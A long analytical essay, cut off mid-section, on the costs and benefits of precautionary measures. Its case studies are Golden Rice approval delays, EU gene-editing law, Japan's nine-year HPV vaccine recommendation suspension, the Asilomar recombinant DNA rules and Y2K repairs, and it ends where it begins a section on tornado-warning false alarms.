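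The first version also contained little beta-carotene, about 1.6 micrograms per gram of rice, and Syngenta did not announce a version with about twenty times as much until 2005. Greenpeace's claim that a two-year-old would have to eat about 3 kg of rice a day was misleading because it assumed that the child got vitamin A from nothing else, but the low beta-carotene content of the early rice gave it some basis. Stein's studies came out in 2006 and 2008, after the richer rice existed, so applying their benefit estimates to 2002 probably overstates what the first version could have done. In WashU's *No clear path for Golden Rice to reach consumers* (2020), Stone and Glover call the claim that the rice was basically ready in 2002 "silly".

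Wesseler and Zilberman (2016), in *Golden Rice*, replied that experienced breeders had expected the rice to be ready by then and that regulation had slowed the breeding. Because regulators approve each event separately, at great expense, developers tend to pick one event and cross it into many varieties. Lighter rules would have let them develop many events at once and drop the bad ones. This is a reasonable argument, and the stunted plants in India show the harm that choosing the wrong event can do. But IRRI did compare nine events, and Wesseler and Zilberman do not estimate how many years lighter rules would have saved.

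The size of the loss depends on how many of the ten years regulation and opposition delayed the crop. If lighter rules would have put a good variety in Indian fields in 2009, three of the ten years would count as delay, and the loss would be about 600,000 life-years before discounting, instead of 2.04 million. If breeding would have taken just as long anyway, the loss for that decade would be zero. The published total is best read as an upper limit on the loss from regulation and opposition under Stein's cautious assumptions, and the yearly figure of about 204,000 life-years as a rough guide to the loss from each year of delay once a good variety exists.

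Even the yearly figure is uncertain. It is based on the assumption that farmers will grow the rice and families will eat it. Beta-carotene breaks down in storage, and undernourished children eat little of the fat they need to absorb it. The main feeding trial gave children balanced meals with plenty of fat, and the journal retracted the paper in 2015 over breaches of ethical procedure. The figure may also be too low. Wesseler and Zilberman left out stunted growth and other effects that researchers had not yet firmly linked to the deficiency, and Stein's optimistic scenario has much larger benefits.

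Breeders later solved the yield problem with a different event, GR2E. Field trials found yields comparable to those of ordinary varieties and enough beta-carotene to meet more than 30% of young children's average vitamin A requirement, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *GM Golden Rice yield and grain quality comparable to conventional counterparts* (2021). The Philippine ban is therefore much clearer evidence of harm from precaution than the Indian decade, though the harm is probably smaller. A 2004 study put the benefit of Golden Rice to the Philippines at $16 million to $88 million a year, but food fortification and vitamin supplements have since done much to reduce vitamin A deficiency, which fell from 40.1% of Filipino children in 2003 to 15.2% in 2008.

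### What approval costs and who can pay

Golden Rice had no commercial sales to pay for its approval. Its developers partnered with Syngenta in 2000, partly because the company knew how to prepare the safety files that regulators require. Such requirements can entrench established companies, and opponents of California's AI bill SB 1047 predicted that it would do the same.

Estimates of the cost vary with what they include. In 2007 the economist Nicholas Kalaitzandonakes and two colleagues used company data to estimate that complying with safety rules for one type of insect-resistant maize cost $7 million to $15 million. A 2011 survey for the industry group CropLife International put the total cost of bringing a trait to market at $136 million, including about $35 million for regulatory testing and registration. In the European Union alone, approval can take more than ten years and cost up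 to €10 million, according to Food Online's *The European Parliament Approves The New Legislation On New Genomic Techniques (NGTs)* (2026). The companies have an incentive to report high costs, but even $7 million is a large sum for a university.

These costs are fixed, so the cost per hectare falls as a developer sells more seed. A company that expects to sell seed for ten million hectares can recover €10 million by charging one euro per hectare. A public institute with a crop for 10,000 hectares would need to charge €1,000 per hectare. This helps explain why companies have put most of their engineered traits into maize, soybeans and cotton.

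In the Philippines, engineered maize now covers 741,000 hectares, while the courts have stopped Golden Rice and a pest-resistant eggplant from a public university. The difference is partly due to cost, but the maize also won approval in 2002, before the lawsuits, and opponents have concentrated on crops that people eat directly. Public institutes can still win approval, as with the iron and zinc rice. But ISAAA's *The Future of Food and Law II* (2026) describes a safety assessment that takes 10 to 14 years, although each official evaluation takes only 35 to 40 working days. Most of the burden is therefore testing, which developers must pay for long before they sell anything.

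Approval costs probably helped concentrate the seed market as a whole, though nobody has cleanly separated their effect from that of other causes. Bayer and Corteva sold about 72% of American maize seed and 66% of soybean seed between 2018 and 2020, according to economists at the US Department of Agriculture. But a few firms already dominated maize seed before the first engineered varieties went on sale in 1996. Patents and the high cost of research also favoured large companies, and in the 2011 survey regulation accounted for only about a quarter of the cost of a new trait.

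The largest companies do not appear to want the strict rules, even though such rules can protect them. ISAAA, which promotes biotech crops, held a workshop with Bayer in September 2025 at which judges, academics and regulators called for a more measured use of the precautionary principle.

### Europe's rules and their partial repeal

European governments became wary of engineered crops in the late 1990s, and the EU approved no new ones from 1998 to 2004. It then resumed approvals under laws that require a separate safety assessment for each genetic modification. EU farmers still grow only one engineered crop, an insect-resistant maize from Monsanto (now Bayer) that was approved in 1998. Caution was reasonable at first, when scientists had few long-term data. But in 2010 the European Commission reviewed 25 years of research that it had funded, by more than 500 groups, and concluded that engineered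 crops were not in themselves riskier than conventionally bred ones, and the EU still kept its rules.

They also spread to techniques that legislators did not have in mind. Gene editing can make a small change in a plant's own DNA without adding foreign genes, and the result may be identical to a natural mutation. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such plants fell under the existing law, which defined engineered crops largely by how they were made. The Commission began work on a separate law in 2021, and the European Parliament approved it on 17 June 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed* (2026).

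The new regulation divides these plants into two categories. According to Lithuania's Ministry of Environment (*European Parliament adopts new rules on genomic techniques*, 2026), the first contains plants whose changes could also occur naturally or through conventional breeding, and the law will treat them much like conventional crops. The second contains all other plants made with the new techniques. Member states may ban farmers from growing plants in the second category, and organic farmers may not use plants from either. Inf'OGM (2026), a French group critical of engineered crops, objects that the law deregulates the vast majority of the new plants.

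The rules on patents will not change, and developers in the first category will have to list relevant patents in a public database. The Commission must also study how patents affect innovation and seed supply, according to *New genomic techniques* (2026). If patents are a large part of why a few companies dominate, cheaper approval alone will not bring in many new competitors.

Most of the regulation will apply only from 2028, about 18 years after the Commission's review found no special danger in engineered crops. Even then, Golden Rice will stay under the old rules because it contains genes from maize and a bacterium.

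## Japan's suspended recommendation of the HPV vaccine

In June 2013, Japan's health ministry stopped recommending the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV). Unlike Golden Rice, which the Philippine courts banned, the vaccine stayed legal, and it was still free, but within a year almost no girls were getting it. The suspension, which the ministry called temporary, lasted until April 2022.

HPV is a common virus that spreads through sex. Most infections clear up, but a persistent infection with certain types can lead to cervical cancer many years later. Types 16 and 18 cause about 60% of cervical cancers in Japan, and the first vaccines were aimed at those two. The vaccine prevents infection but does not cure it, so girls need it before they become sexually active. A Swedish study of 1.67 million women found that the rate of invasive cervical cancer was 88% lower among those vaccinated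 before they turned 17 than among the unvaccinated. In England, no woman aged 20 to 24 died of cervical cancer between 2020 and 2024, according to *HPV vaccine means young women are no longer dying from cervical cancer*, published by the vaccine alliance Gavi. In Japan, the disease kills nearly 2,800 women a year.

### The decision of June 2013

Japan began paying for HPV vaccination in 2010, and about 70% of eligible girls were soon getting it. *Resilience to HPV vaccine safety scares in seven countries* (Ellingson, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes the scare that followed. In March 2013 the newspaper Asahi Shimbun ran a story about a teenager who had difficulty walking and doing arithmetic after her vaccination. Other papers followed. Parents, doctors, lawyers and politicians formed a victims' group, and videos of girls with uncontrollable movements spread on television and online. In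 April the health ministry added the vaccine to the national immunisation programme anyway. In May its committee on adverse reactions examined the cases and found no sign that the vaccine was to blame, but in June the committee suspended the recommendation.

The committee reasoned that some girls had persistent pain and that nobody could rule out a link with the vaccine. According to *A Reassessment of Serious Adverse Events After Human Papillomavirus Vaccination*, the ministry was to suspend its recommendation until it could give the public appropriate safety information.

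The reports were a good reason to investigate but a weaker reason to stop recommending the vaccine, since the committee had found nothing a month earlier and a World Health Organization (WHO) panel had just reaffirmed that the vaccine was safe. Still, *Potential for cervical cancer incidence and death resulting from Japan's current policy* (Yagi, Ueda and colleagues, 2020) calls the first response "understandable", though it condemns the long suspension.

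### How far coverage fell

The share of girls vaccinated in a given year fell from 70% to under 1%, the figures usually reported, but coverage varied more by birth year. *Human Papillomavirus Vaccination by Birth Fiscal Year in Japan* (Yagi, Ueda and colleagues, 2024) calculates coverage for each birth year from national records, which list vaccinations only by age. It found that 72% of girls born from 1994 to 1999 had received at least one dose, compared with 4.6% of those born from 2000 to 2003. The rate was 14% for girls born in 2000, some of whom had their first dose just before the suspension, and was below 1% only for those born in 2002.

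A large part of the drop seems to have occurred because families no longer received a letter or any other official notice about the vaccine after the ministry told local authorities to stop promoting it. In 2020 the ministry asked local governments to start posting information to eligible girls again, though it still did not recommend the vaccine. Among girls in their last year of eligibility, the share who got a first dose rose from 1.2% for those born in 2003 to 9.2% for those born in 2004 and 20.3% for those born in 2005. The announcement in November 2021 that the recommendation would return may have contributed to the last increase.

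### Whether the vaccine caused the symptoms

The best-known Japanese evidence comes from Nagoya. In 2015 the local branch of a victims' association asked the mayor for an investigation, and the city posted an anonymous questionnaire to all 71,177 female residents born between April 1994 and April 2001. The researchers and the association together chose the 24 symptoms it covered, which included severe headaches, memory loss and difficulty walking. *No association between HPV vaccine and reported post-vaccination symptoms* (Suzuki and Hosono, 2018) analysed 29,846 replies, about 70% of them from or about vaccinated girls.

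The symptoms were about as common among unvaccinated respondents. Severe headaches affected 10.4% of vaccinated and 10.3% of unvaccinated respondents, and 2.0% of each group had forgotten basic written characters. After Suzuki and Hosono adjusted for age, none of the 24 symptoms was significantly more common among the vaccinated.

Suzuki and Hosono found, however, that vaccinated girls were more likely to have seen a doctor about heavy or irregular periods and severe headaches. When the researchers left out symptoms that had begun before the vaccination years, vaccinated girls were more likely to have seen a doctor for 13 of the 24 symptoms, and more likely to have had weakness in the hands and feet. Suzuki and Hosono think that girls who had read the newspapers were quicker to see a doctor about symptoms they would have had anyway. This is plausible, because the vaccinated girls saw doctors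 more often but mostly did not have more symptoms.

In the survey, vaccinated girls were less likely than unvaccinated girls to report fatigue, dizziness and cold feet, which an HPV vaccine would not prevent. The unvaccinated girls were probably less healthy to begin with, which could hide a small harm from the vaccine. Only 43% of the questionnaires came back, and a postal survey cannot detect very rare illnesses. Two other researchers, Yaju and Tsubaki, reanalysed the data in 2019, accounting for the time between vaccination and symptoms, and reported a possible association.

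But other evidence supports Suzuki and Hosono's main result. A second, national survey, reported in December 2016, found that unvaccinated girls also had such symptoms. Large studies abroad found no increase in the pain and circulation disorders that Japanese doctors had suspected the vaccine of causing.

A few critics remain unconvinced. 薬害オンブズパースン会議, a Japanese group that campaigns against drug injuries, claims in *ＨＰＶワクチンの男性への定期接種化に反対する意見書* (2025) that new victims increased sharply after Japan resumed the recommendation. Reports would increase anyway when many more girls get the vaccine, so the increase is little evidence of harm without a comparison with unvaccinated girls.

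### The projected cancers and deaths

In The Lancet Public Health in February 2020, Kate Simms and colleagues estimated the harm from the fall in vaccination. Their model, Policy1-Cervix, simulates how HPV passes between people, how infections turn into cancer, and how screening and treatment change the outcome. Using Japanese data on infection, screening, cancer cases and deaths, they compared the actual fall with a scenario in which coverage had stayed at about 70%. For women born from 1994 to 2007, they projected 24,600 to 27,300 extra cases of cervical cancer and 5,000 to 5,700 extra deaths over the women's lifetimes.

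Hokkaido University's *HPV vaccine hesitancy in Japan could result in 5,000 additional death* (2020) reports a model's estimate that, if coverage stayed below 1%, Japan would have about 60,000 preventable cases of cervical cancer and 10,000 preventable deaths over the next fifty years. Japan could still avoid 70% to 80% of these cases and deaths if it vaccinated 70% of 12-year-olds and half of those aged 13 to 20 in 2020, using a newer vaccine against nine types of the virus.

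The 2020 estimate by Yagi and colleagues is higher, at about 4,600 extra cancers and 1,150 extra deaths for each birth year after 2000. Simms's figures work out to 3,100 to 3,400 cancers and 600 to 700 deaths per birth year. Simms's model is the better guide because it includes screening and treatment, whereas Yagi's team assumed that a woman's cancer risk is proportional to her risk of infection.

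About three million more girls born from 2000 to 2007 would have had the vaccine if coverage had stayed at 70%. Simms's totals therefore amount to roughly one extra cancer for every 115 girls who missed it, and one extra death for every 560. The suspension would have been justified only if the vaccine did comparable harm about as often. In the Nagoya survey, about one vaccinated girl in 290 said she had at some point lost the ability to walk normally. Even if the vaccine had caused all of those cases, which it almost certainly did not, they would have been less than half as common as the cancers it would have prevented.

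However, Simms's totals include the effects of the whole fall in coverage, and the newspapers would have frightened parents even if the ministry had not suspended its recommendation. Denmark had a similar scare but kept the vaccine in its national programme. Newspaper stories and a television documentary cut coverage there to 47% in 2016, and it recovered to 89% by 2024 after a national campaign. One modelling study estimates that the fall in Danish coverage will eventually cause up to 180 cancers and 45 deaths. Japan has about 21 times as many people, so a similar scare without a suspension might have caused about 950 deaths there. On that rough comparison, the scare alone accounts for perhaps a fifth of the Japanese deaths, and the suspension for most of the rest.

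### Infections and abnormal cells by birth year

Researchers can't check the projected cancers yet, because the oldest women in the affected group are only about 26, but they can look for earlier signs such as infection. 関根, 玉城 and colleagues (2026), in *HPVワクチンに関する最新情報*, review a study of women aged 20 and 21 who came for cervical screening in Niigata. From 2015 to 2019, when about nine in ten of the women had been vaccinated, 0.5% or fewer were infected with type 16 or 18. In 2020, when only 42% had been vaccinated, 1.7% were infected. That is about 11 women out of 646, so the size of the rise is uncertain.

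Screening for abnormal cells gives larger numbers. *Dynamic changes in Japan’s prevalence of abnormal findings in cervical cytology* found that in seven municipalities, 4.35% of 20-year-olds born in 1993, who were too old for the subsidised vaccine, had abnormal results, compared with 2.99% of those born a year later. A later study of 24 municipalities found a rate of 5.0% among women born in 2000, close to the rate predicted for Japan without the vaccine. 上田 (2025), in *生まれ年度ごとの HPV ワクチン接種状況と子宮頸がん罹患リスクの評価*, added another birth year from the suspension and again found a higher rate.

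Most abnormal cells never become cancer, so severe changes are a better indicator. *Cervical Cancer Protection in Japan* (Yagi, Ueda et al., 2021) reports that these fell from 0.17% of women screened before the vaccine to 0.02% in the vaccinated generation. Only about a quarter of Japanese women in their twenties go for screening, and they may differ from those who don't. Even so, a rate that falls when vaccination starts and rises when it stops is hard to explain except as an effect of the vaccine.

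When the recommendation returned in April 2022, the government also offered free doses to women born from 1997 to 2007 who had missed them. Many waited until the offer was about to end. Among women born in 2002, 26% had their first dose in the programme's third year, more than in the first two years together. 八木 (2026) told a ministry committee in *HPVワクチンの2025年度末までの累積接種率* that by March 2026, coverage was between 43% and 50% for each birth year from 2000 to 2003.

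These women have closed nearly two thirds of the gap to 70% coverage, but most were vaccinated in their twenties, and late doses protect less. In the Swedish study, women vaccinated between 17 and 30 had 53% less cancer than the unvaccinated, compared with 88% less for those vaccinated younger. Danish researchers found at most a 15% reduction among women vaccinated at 20 or older, which they could not distinguish from no effect. If late doses work as well in Japan as they did in Sweden, these women will recover about two fifths of the protection they lost, or about a tenth if the Danish figures apply. Both are well below what Simms and colleagues thought possible for a programme that started in 2020 and reached people at younger ages.

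### Why a temporary measure lasted almost nine years

A short suspension would have done very little harm. Girls could get free doses until they were about 16, so those who missed a year could catch up. Yagi's team calculated in 2020 that 94% of the extra cancers among women born in 2003 became unavoidable only in their last year of eligibility. Women born in 2000 were the first to miss out, when their eligibility ended in March 2017. On this model, the ministry could have resumed its recommendation as late as the spring of 2016 and avoided nearly all of the harm. The model optimistically assumes that coverage would have recovered at once, but the ministry still had plenty of time.

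In December 2013 the committee classified the symptoms as a "functional somatic syndrome", a condition in which people have real symptoms without a physical disease that explains them, and said the vaccine was not the cause. The ministry came close to restoring the recommendation, but Ellingson and colleagues report that headlines such as "Committee Says It's All in Their Head" and pressure from the victims' group prevented it, and that this happened repeatedly for years. The ministry accepted in January 2014 that the vaccine had not caused the symptoms, but it wanted more studies before promoting the vaccine again. In December 2015 the WHO's vaccine safety committee warned that Japan was leaving young women exposed to preventable cancers.

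The suspension lasted partly because of its terms. The ministry was to resume the recommendation when it could give the public appropriate information, but there was no deadline and no particular finding that would meet this condition. Apparently nobody had a duty to decide when it had been met, either, so the suspension continued even when the committee rejected the link with the vaccine.

Officials probably also expected more blame for acting than for waiting, though there is no direct evidence of their motives. If the ministry had resumed its recommendation and a girl had fallen ill the next week, her parents could have blamed it, and campaigners and lawyers were already there to help them. Asking for another study exposed an official to almost no criticism, because a woman who develops cancer in 2045 will not know whether a letter recommending the vaccine in 2015 would have prevented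 it. The people killed by pollution from German coal plants were just as hard to identify.

The delay also made the fear worse. Public concern grew the longer the suspension lasted, according to research cited in a 2024 paper by Yagi and colleagues. Parents could reasonably suppose that a government would not withhold its recommendation for years without a reason. Opponents of vaccination in other countries also cited the Japanese decision.

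New safety evidence does not seem to have ended the suspension, since the main Japanese surveys were several years old by 2021. But political pressure had changed. From July 2020, a group of governing-party lawmakers pressed for the recommendation to return, according to headlines in the trade publication Jiho. Plaintiffs suing over the vaccine opposed them. In August 2021 the health minister still did not plan to act before October, but in November the government decided to restore the recommendation from April 2022.

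An expiry date would have made the recommendation return by default. Suppose the ministry had suspended it for six months, after which it would return unless the committee found evidence of harm. The committee's finding in December 2013 would have been enough to end the suspension, and anyone who wanted to prolong it would have had to defend that choice. In the 1970s, scientists and officials relaxed their limits on gene-splicing experiments as evidence of safety accumulated. One risk of an expiry date is that the precaution could end before a slow-developing harm appears. A renewable term would reduce that risk, provided that whoever renews it has to publish the evidence.

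## Recombinant DNA and the Y2K bug

The biologists who asked for limits on gene splicing were mostly people who wanted to do it themselves. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put genes from a monkey virus called SV40 into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. SV40 causes tumours in hamsters. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at another laboratory, called Berg to object that the bacteria might copy the virus's genes and spread them, and Berg postponed the experiment.

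There was little evidence of danger. Early polio vaccines had accidentally given SV40 to large numbers of people, and scientists who reviewed the data in January 1973 found no sign of extra cancers among them. But nobody had experience with SV40's genes inside gut bacteria. That same year, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer found a much easier way to join DNA from different organisms, making what biologists call recombinant DNA.

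### The pause and the Asilomar rules

In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, including Cohen and Boyer, asked scientists everywhere to pause experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and experiments that would splice in DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours. Cook-Deegan wrote in *Do Research Moratoria Work?* that he knew of nobody who broke the pause. It ended in February 1975, when about 150 people, nearly all molecular biologists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California.

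In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) reported the meeting's agreement that most work could go ahead in laboratories whose precautions matched the estimated risk. For experiments of minimal risk, scientists only had to wear a laboratory coat and not eat at the bench. High-risk work needed air locks, filtered or incinerated exhaust air and a shower on the way out. For riskier experiments, scientists would also use weakened bacteria that could hardly grow outside the laboratory. A few experiments, such as splicing DNA from highly dangerous microbes, had to wait. Berg and his colleagues called these risk grades "interim assignments" and expected to revise them up or down.

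The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) adopted these terms as interim rules within a day of the conference. It issued full guidelines in June 1976, with four grades of laboratory from P1 to P4. In 1977 specialists concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to turn into an epidemic germ. The NIH first relaxed the rules substantially at the end of 1978, according to *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991). Fredrickson was the NIH's director at the time, so he was partly assessing his own work.

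By 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated, and high-school students were doing some of them. Berg and Singer (1995), in *The recombinant DNA controversy*, reported millions of experiments in twenty years with no documented harm to public health.

### The price of the delay

The pause lasted seven months, but some experiments were delayed for longer. Stern (1995), in *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research*, calls the pause a two-year moratorium because he counts up to the guidelines of June 1976. Two years is too long for experiments that the interim rules already allowed, but about right for those that had to wait for secure laboratories or weakened bacteria. Some work stayed difficult until the end of 1978, more than four years after the pause began.

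Human insulin is the best product for testing the effect, because several teams were racing to make it in bacteria. Early in 1977, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, copied the rat insulin gene using a carrier, a small ring of DNA, that the NIH had approved but not yet formally certified. He destroyed the bacteria in March and repeated the work with a carrier certified in April, and his laboratory chiefs announced the result in May. The mistake delayed the team by two or three months without making anyone safer, since, as Cook-Deegan notes, the certified carrier was the less safe of the two.

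The Harvard team lost more. Its leader, Walter Gilbert, needed a P4 laboratory to work with the human insulin gene, so he and his students flew to Porton Down, the British germ-warfare establishment. In the DNA Learning Center's *Government restrictions on working with recombinant DNA, Walter Gilbert*, he recalls that they worked there for a month and failed. The Californian company Genentech avoided the strictest rules by building its insulin genes from chemicals instead of copying them from human cells. It succeeded in August 1978, and American regulators approved the insulin for sale in 1982.

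Without the pause, somebody might have made insulin by gene splicing sooner, but probably not two years sooner. Stern points out that biologists greatly improved their methods for reading and building genes during the pause, and Genentech's approach depended on building them. Berg and Singer blame the slow arrival of products on unforeseen technical difficulties. A delay of up to a year seems a fair guess. Meanwhile, people with diabetes used insulin from pigs and cows. It kept them alive, though supplies were limited and it caused bad reactions in some patients, according to the National Science Foundation.

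Delay could have done more harm in the case of growth hormone, which doctors then took from the pituitary glands of corpses. Some batches carried Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder. More than a hundred people in France died of it, most of whom had been treated between late 1983 and mid-1985. Genentech made the hormone in bacteria in 1979, but American regulators did not approve it until October 1985. If the DNA rules delayed the company by a year, and if French doctors would have switched as soon as they could, some of those patients might have lived without the rules. But most of the wait was for drug testing and approval, which Asilomar had not lengthened.

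This is small compared with the harm of an epidemic. Suppose the losses from the pause and the rules were equivalent to ten deaths (C), an escaped germ would have killed 100,000 people (L), and the precautions removed a tenth of the risk (e = 0.1). The break-even probability is then 10/(0.1 × 100,000), or 0.1%. The weakest part of this calculation is e. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) reports that some of the "disabled" bacteria turned out to be hardier than their designers thought. It also points out that halving the rate of escapes halves the harm from a germ that causes stomach aches, but only briefly postpones the harm from one that could end civilisation with a single escape.

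### Why the precaution was cheap

The pause was short because Berg's group planned its end from the start, and the letter announcing it called for an international meeting in early 1975 to decide what came next. Japan set no such date when it suspended its HPV vaccine recommendation. American scientists waited about a year and a half for looser rules after the 1977 finding that the laboratory strain was safe, while Japanese girls waited more than eight years for the recommendation to resume after their ministry's committee had cleared the vaccine.

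Grading also limited the burden, because the strictest rules applied to only a small share of the experiments. The rules were conditions attached to NIH grants, so officials could rewrite them without a vote in Congress. Companies followed them voluntarily. Members of Congress introduced sixteen bills to regulate the research over a few years, but none passed. This was fortunate, because a statute written in 1977 would have reflected that year's fears and taken another vote in Congress to change.

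The people in charge could judge new results quickly because they were producing them, but some of them lacked experience with infectious disease. At Asilomar, the British bacteriologist Ephraim Anderson asked the members of one panel to raise their hands if they had handled germs that cause epidemics, and they sheepishly admitted that they had too little experience. More experts on infection might have settled the fear about *E. coli* before 1977. Anderson and a colleague had brought results to the meeting suggesting that the laboratory strain rarely passed its genes to other gut bacteria.

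### Complaints from both sides

Some scientists thought the whole exercise was unnecessary. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, had signed the 1974 letter, but by the time of the conference he wanted the pause lifted without elaborate restrictions. He, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg voted against the final statement, and Lederberg feared that its recommendations would harden into legislation. Public alarm also led Cambridge, Massachusetts, to ban the research temporarily, and protesters disrupted a meeting at the National Academy of Sciences in 1977. That month an interviewer asked Berg whether he would raise the alarm again, and he said he did not know, according to the magazine Distillations.

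Other critics thought the scientists had done too little. A group called Science for the People sent an open letter to Asilomar arguing that molecular biologists could not wisely regulate themselves and that the pause should continue until the public had a say. The organisers had also deliberately left biological weapons and the genetic engineering of people off the agenda. Marken objects in *Governance Frameworks for Biotechnologies Beyond Conventional Containment* that the Asilomar approach equated safety with containment, which does not help with organisms meant for release, such as engineered crops.

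Berg and Singer say that because the 1970s debate focused on the novelty of the technique, regulators later judged crops by how they were made, and tested a plant with one known change more strictly than a conventionally bred plant with many unknown ones. If they are right, Asilomar is partly responsible for the harm caused by Golden Rice's long approval, and its precautions were a small burden only inside the laboratory.

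It is harder to say whether the warning was a false alarm. Fredrickson insists that nobody may use the later safety record to judge the decision, and he is right that whether a warning was a false alarm depends on the evidence of its time. Grace found that scientists still disagree about whether their predecessors should have known better. Berg's group said that nobody could yet estimate the danger and asked for a few months to think; it did not predict an epidemic. The evidence of 1974 supported that position, but the evidence for keeping strict rules after 1977 was much weaker.

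### The two-digit year

Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s saved expensive computer memory by storing years as two digits, so that 1965 became 65. In 2000, a program might read 00 as 1900. A pension office calculating the age of someone born in 1965 would then subtract 65 from 00 and get minus 65. Fixing this only required finding each date and adding the missing digits, but dates were scattered through millions of lines of old code. People also worried about the chips inside lifts, power stations and medical equipment. The New York Review of Books estimated that there were about 50 billion such chips and reported that it was nearly impossible to find out which would fail.

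Governments and companies spent up to $500 billion worldwide on the Y2K bug. Australia spent an estimated 12 billion Australian dollars, about 630 per person. Some people stored water and tinned food. In November 1999 a British task force advised travellers to avoid Italy and Germany for five weeks around the new year.

Very little happened. In Australia and New Zealand, the worst failure reported in the first hour was a bus ticket machine that printed the wrong date. The Irish Times' *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise* mentions an American spy satellite that was out of action for a few days. In the most harmful failure, a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the ages of pregnant women from January until staff noticed in May. More than 150 women received wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Two had abortions as a result, and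 four whom the hospital had classed as low-risk gave birth to babies with the condition.

The people who did the repairs took the quiet night as proof of their success. Within a week, Keith Rankin (2000) argued in *Rankin On Thursday* that the benefits had exceeded the costs. The US government's Y2K council cited surveys in which more than 70% of companies had found Y2K faults before the new year and fixed them without the public noticing.

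John Quiggin, an Australian economist who had doubted the danger in print in 1999, concluded in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of the money spent on the Y2K bug was wasted. Italy's official committee on the problem first met in February 1999, and the country did little beyond its most critical systems. Many small firms and schools did nothing. They had few, if any, problems. Quiggin took the surveys to show that most companies could have waited for faults to appear and then fixed them, an approach he calls "fix on failure". He would have reserved thorough repairs for systems that could not be allowed to stop.

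Quiggin also argues that people could have known this in advance. Many organisations began their 2000 financial year in April or July 1999, so their accounting programs had to handle the new date months early, and some were badly prepared. The consultancy Gartner had expected 35% of all failures to occur during 1999, which implied about twice as many in 2000. Nobody reported a critical system failure in 1999, so Quiggin's best estimate for 2000 was zero.

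That estimate is less certain than it sounds. If failures occur independently, a year with none is still compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true average of about three a year. Applying Gartner's ratio to that average gives five or six for 2000. Many large organisations had also repaired their critical systems before the test, so it is weak evidence of how those systems would have performed without repair, though better evidence about ordinary payrolls and accounts.

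Managers had reasons to overspend regardless of the evidence. Anyone who recommended waiting would be blamed for a breakdown and, in the United States, probably sued. Nobody would be blamed for repairing too much, because a quiet new year would look like success. Japanese health officials faced similar incentives when they kept asking for more studies of the HPV vaccine.

### Telling a prevented disaster from a false alarm

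The economist W. Brian Arthur (2000), in *What Is Today's Most Important Unreported Story?*, told a parable about a German town that hired rat preventers at great expense before the year 1000. No rats came, and the city fathers complained about the cost. The absence of rats could not settle the argument, because it would be expected whether the preventers had done their job or there had never been any rats. The town needed to know what had happened in a similar town that hired nobody.

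Italy and the small firms that did little to prepare for Y2K help show what would have happened without the repairs, but they are imperfect comparisons because they may have faced less risk to begin with. Defenders of the repairs said that less prepared countries depended less on computers, which may be true of poor countries but is hard to believe of Italy. The argument is stronger for small firms, since a shop with one new computer had far less to lose than a bank running programs from 1970.

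Countries that worked hard to fix the Y2K bug may also have protected countries that did little. When an American software company corrected its product, Italian customers got the corrected version too. Quiggin replies that this could not have helped if, as the experts claimed, people had to check vast numbers of devices one by one, and that Australia could have waited for American corrections as Italy did. His reply is a good argument against Australia's extra spending, but it does not show that the original corrections were unnecessary, because if every country had waited, there would have been none to copy.

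Waiting to fix systems until they fail works only if people notice the failures. Organizations that did little to prepare for Y2K may have had faults that went unnoticed or unreported. Small firms had no reason to report a fault that they fixed the same afternoon, and Sheffield's staff missed theirs for months.

Evidence is hardest to get for critical systems. Even Italy worked on those, so there was no large group of unrepaired banks or pension offices to compare with the repaired ones. Programmers could, however, test such a system directly by setting a test computer's clock forward to 2000 and watching what it did. An anecdote written in reply to Quiggin's later essay describes the right kind of evidence. An engineer who had worked on medical laboratory software wrote that his team had found faults that would have affected a company testing samples from millions of patients in Queensland.

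Y2K warnings about old financial and administrative programs were justified, and the repairs probably prevented real trouble, though not the collapse of society. Warnings that embedded chips would disable lifts and power stations were false alarms by early 1999 at the latest. Quiggin points out that a device that depended on the date would have failed whenever somebody changed its battery, so engineers had good reason not to design critical equipment that way. Much of the effort spent checking small firms and household devices was wasted. Nobody knows how much of the $500 billion went to each category, because governments hardly tried to find out. Australia's official account of its programme was 17 pages long and did not compare costs with benefits. Twenty-five years on, Quiggin wrote in *Y2K* that almost nobody had changed their mind.

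Outcomes with and without strict rules are easier to compare for recombinant DNA, because the NIH relaxed its rules. Scientists then did the same kinds of experiment in ordinary laboratories millions of times, and no epidemic followed. The strict rules had therefore prevented little or no harm from those experiments. This evidence does not cover work with the most dangerous microbes, which still takes place behind air locks.

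Officials who relax a precaution in stages can learn at each stage whether they needed it, but this is safe only if any harm would appear early and on a scale that people could survive. Relaxing precautions this way was a reasonable risk with a weakened strain of *E. coli* in 1978, but it would have been reckless with a germ that might kill millions before anyone traced it to a laboratory.

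## Tornado warnings and the loss of trust

Researchers have used tornado warnings to study whether a false alarm makes people ignore the next warning. Y2K cannot show this because it happened only once, but counties in the south-eastern United States receive two or three tornado warnings a year on average.

### How forecasters issue and score warnings

Forecasters at the US National Weather Service's 122 local offices issue a tornado warning when radar or a spotter's report suggests that a tornado has formed or soon will. They also rely on experience of how storms develop and sometimes on instinct, according to *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (Trainor, Nagele and colleagues, 2015). The warning covers the area on the storm's likely path. Sirens, phones and broadcasters pass it on, and the service advises people to shelter at once.

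Most tornado warnings are false alarms. The National Weather Service tracks them with the false-alarm ratio, the share of warnings that expire without a tornado in the warned area. Trainor and colleagues put the ratio at 74% over five years. The service's current goal is 71% or less, according to *Independent Evaluation of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration's National Weather Service* (Bewley, Brinson and colleagues, 2025).

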